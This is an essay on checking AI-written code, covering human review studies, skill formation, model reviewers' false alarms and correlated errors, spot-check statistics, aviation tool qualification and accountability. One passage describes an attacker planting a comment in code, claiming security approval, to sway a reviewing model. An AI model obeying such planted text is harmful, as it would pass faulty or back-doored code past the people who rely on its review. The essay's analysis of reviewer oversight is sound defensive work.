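Most software has no machine-checked proof, and even a proved program usually has unproved code around it. A team that no longer reads all this code can have models review it, have people read a sample, or demand evidence about the tool that wrote it. These methods are mainly for finding faults, but human review also had other uses.

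### What human review delivered

Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) classified 570 comments from code reviews at Microsoft. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of the 873 programmers surveyed ranked it first. Yet only 78 comments (14%) concerned defects, and most of those pointed out simple mistakes in logic, such as a missed special case. The largest group, 165 comments (29%), suggested improvements to working code, for example by making it easier to read. The next largest was questions and answers about what a change did and why.

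Counting comments is a rough measure, since one comment about a security hole may matter more than fifty about variable names. It also misses most of what reviewers learn, because a reviewer who comes to understand a feature by reading a change has no need to comment. Only 12 comments were explicitly about passing on knowledge, but 16 of the 17 people interviewed gave learning as a reason for reviewing.

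Understanding the code also helps reviewers find defects. The programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Nine in ten took longer to review unfamiliar files, and most said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, often about subtler problems. A team that stops reading its code will therefore have fewer people who could review it well later.

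### When nobody can diagnose a failure

To repair a program, a developer must first find the relevant code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of developers working with AI, found that participants who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others had typed almost none of their code but were just as fast, because their team's standing instructions had made the agent use a structure they already knew. Another participant kept track by reading the name of every function the agent wrote. One developer recalled submitting mostly AI-written code in their first month at work and being unable to explain its structure to a reviewer who asked.

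In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how AI help affects learning. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write complete solutions if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. The paper and Anthropic's summary give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

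Scores in the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
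| Repeatedly had it check and fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more interested from the start. The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested newcomers to one library, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose their skills over years of using agents. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments are too small to show what is happening across the workforce, and that usage data from AI products doesn't record what people learn.

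People may also fail to notice that they don't understand a change. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, observes that a programmer who alters unfamiliar code by hand won't get far without understanding it. But once a model's change has passed the tests, someone can approve it without understanding it.

A 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the AI code review vendor CodeRabbit, suggests that much human review is already not very thorough. In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

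### Models as reviewers

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had escaped the company's engineers and its checks at the time, so catching a third would have been a substantial improvement. But the figure comes from the vendor and doesn't measure how often the reviewer would have flagged sound changes.

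False alarms can make a reviewer useless. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test called RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one with a bug. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and its automated reviewer catches 48 of those. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of the 950 sound changes, it raises 19 false alarms, and most of its warnings are right. If it rejects 59% of them, it raises about 560 false alarms, and only 8% of its warnings are right, so people would soon learn to ignore it.

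A reviewer that rewrites code can also break it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the program, and returned either the original or its own corrected version. The table shows how many final programs passed the hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
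|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 and broke 5. This was a large improvement, but the reviewed programs were still no better than Claude's unreviewed ones, which cost about half as much. Rerunning the old tests after a review would catch some of the damage.

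*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are replacing human reviewers, but concedes that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, whereas a model may approve it without comment. It recommends requiring several reviewers, possibly based on different models, to agree. It also warns that an attacker can put instructions for the reviewing model in the code. A comment saying that the security team has already approved a function might sway a model, and if it sways one, it may sway others.

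### When reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of faults, and a change goes through only if both accept it. If they make their mistakes independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if they miss shares p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes,

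share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same factual claims. Across 15 models with public weights, the average correlation between two models' mistakes in their written answers was 0.25. At that correlation, the two reviewers above would both miss 9% + 0.25 × 21%, or about 14%, of the faults. The correlation may be different for code.

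People often suggest choosing reviewers from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using judgments read from the models' internal activity instead of their answers. In one version of the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For the two reviewers, this would cut the share missed by both from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each reviewer's misses from 30% to 20% would cut it to 9.8%. Improving the reviewers can therefore help more than choosing less closely related ones.

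The two goals may conflict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. It also found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between them, so a team can't judge whether models are independent from the names of their suppliers.

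In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this kind of self-review on code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Giving Claude a fresh session, without the conversation in which it had written the work, made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because the records of Claude's reviews lack its original output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

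Nobody has a list of the faults that both reviewers missed, so Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test for shared errors. The tester asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one, the test reveals 6 shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. It misses the other 4 because they look like ordinary agreement.

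A team could similarly ask its reviewers whether a function can ever return a negative number and whether it never does, then check that the answers are consistent. Two reviewers who are consistently wrong would still pass.

### Reading a sample

People can also read some of the changes. If they read 5% at random and catch 60% of the faults in what they read, they find about 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of all the faults. If 200 of 10,000 changes contain one fault each, the 500 changes they read will contain about 10 faults. They will find about 6, and about 194 will remain.

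Spot checks remove few faults, but they give a reasonable estimate of how many there are. A team that finds 6 can divide by 0.03, the share of all faults that the checks find, and conclude that there were about 200. The estimate is rough, because a team could find 6 by chance if the total were anywhere from about 70 to 435. It also depends on knowing that readers catch 60% of the faults in the changes they read, which the team can measure by planting faults in some of the changes.

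Random reading works well for catching a mistake that an agent repeats. If the same mistake occurs in 100 separate changes, and readers have a 3% chance of catching it in each, the chance that they catch it at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. They can then search for the other occurrences. A back door that occurs in only one change still has a 97% chance of going unnoticed.

Readers find more faults when they choose changes by risk instead of at random. Suppose the riskiest 5% of changes contain 40% of the faults, and readers catch 60% of the faults in the changes they read. They would then find 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of all faults, eight times as many as with random reading. Of the 200 faults, readers would find 48 and overlook 32, and the other 120 would be in changes that nobody reads. Even if a perfect ranking put every faulty change in the riskiest 5%, readers would find only 60% of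 the faults, because they would still miss some in the changes they read.

Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. Such rules are easy to apply because they depend on what a change could damage, but they may miss a dangerous change that looks harmless. For example, the attackers who put a back door in xz hid most of it in files labelled as test data.

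Statistical rankings may also work less well on unfamiliar material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models had accepted. When given one of these and a true claim that the models had also accepted, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on. On new kinds of data, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

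If people read only the changes ranked as risky, they learn nothing about the quality of the rest. A team might therefore spend most of its reading time on risky changes and some on a random sample of the others. If the sample contains serious faults, the ranking needs to change. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

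### How aviation treats an unchecked tool

Makers of aircraft software have long had to justify relying on tools. DO-178C, an airborne software standard accepted by aviation authorities, grades software by how critical it is, with level A the most critical. It requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. To qualify a tool, they must provide enough evidence to rely on it in a particular project. A companion standard, DO-330, describes that evidence.

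The evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. LDRA, which sells testing tools, summarises the levels of evidence, which run from 1 (strictest) to 5 (lightest).

| Software level | The tool could insert an error | The tool could miss an error, and its results justify reducing other work | The tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
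| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper, not official policy, gives an example of a level 1 tool. The tool turns diagrams into source code for level A software, and nobody compares the code with the diagrams. It must meet 76 objectives. Most tools are at level 5, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence of how the tool was developed.

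Compilers could insert errors too, but they usually need no qualification because the project tests the compiled program. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, quotes the standard's extra requirement for level A, that developers verify any machine code that nobody can trace directly to a source statement. For example, an Ada compiler may insert instructions to check that an index is within its list, even though the source code doesn't contain that check.

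According to AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study*, one accepted method is to identify and verify the untraceable code that a compiler generates. This addresses translators that add behaviour, one of the five classes of invisible failure, provided that nobody has tampered with the compiler. Thompson's compiler added its password only to the login program, so a study of how it translated other programs would not have found it.

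### Could a model qualify?

A coding model can insert errors, so it belongs in the table column with the strictest levels. Under DO-330's rules, the model would need no qualification if the project independently verified all its output. A team could then use a model to write aircraft software today, but the team would still have to do all the checking.

If nobody verified the model's code for level A software, the model would have to qualify at level 1. A paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that at levels 1 to 4, the tools used to build or check a tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a model, these might include the training software and any other models that wrote or filtered its training data. Suppliers now replace their models every few months, and *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that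 each new version of a tool must go through the long and expensive qualification process again.

A more basic difficulty is that a plain-English prompt has no defined correct output, whereas a tool that translates diagrams has one for each diagram. It therefore isn't clear what a team certifying an AI code generator would be trying to show.

A model that only reviews code looks easier to qualify, because it can miss an error but can't insert one. In principle, it might need only level 5, or level 4 if the team used its approval to justify dropping other checks on the most critical software. The team would still have to state which errors the model detects and show that it detects them reliably. Reliability is hard to show for a model that catches most bugs in small hardware designs but only a third of the bugs behind real incidents.

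It is more promising to qualify the tool that checks the model's work and leave the model itself unqualified. DO-330 already discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. A proof checker would suit this role because it does one well-defined job and changes less often than a model. The team would still have to justify the specification and the proof's other assumptions.

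Regulators have so far kept to the same principle. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, said in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. It said that a tool whose output is relied on in safety-related work without such checks should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper presents this as EASA's approach and doesn't explain what evidence would qualify a coding model.

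More detailed rules are coming, though much of the work concerns AI that helps to operate aircraft or manage traffic. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and consulted on further guidance until August 2026. Slides from June 2026 by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. They also list an aviation standard on AI, ED-324, planned for the end of the year. In the United States, the FAA tells developers in its roadmap for AI safety to treat AI as a tool, not a human, and to assign responsibility clearly.

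### Who answers for unread code?

LeadDev asked its respondents who is accountable for a change if one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. The requester may be easy to identify but, like the developer who couldn't explain their own submission, may not know why the code does what it does.

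A Stanford Law School article considers what would happen if an access control system failed because of an error that no person had seen. A customer might blame the engineers who designed the process, the supplier of the model, or the company that sold the product. The article argues that product liability, professional licensing and warranties all assume that somebody looked at the work. The seller's contract probably still offers the software "as is", in much the same words as when people wrote and reviewed every line.

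Telling customers how a company built its software doesn't currently help them much. The company could truthfully say that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it against replicas of real services, and that the score exceeded a threshold. But no industry standard defines an adequate score, and procurement checklists don't cover whether the agents that write the code share blind spots with those that test it. The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty tied to such measures, but says nobody has done so yet, partly because insurers can't price the risk.

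There is a strong case for holding the seller responsible, whatever a contract says. The seller chose the agents and the checks, decided how much of the code people would read, and can withdraw a bad release. Customers usually can't see how those decisions were made. The model's supplier may share the blame, for example if the model contains a back door, but the supplier doesn't decide whether a company ships unread code in a security product.

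Within the company, responsibility has little effect unless it carries consequences. Gill says most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes ship without human review, but the company tracks the defects that each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their changes until their record improves. This works only if a company can trace defects to the changes that caused them. In the LeadDev survey, just 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said their organisations track no measures of code review.
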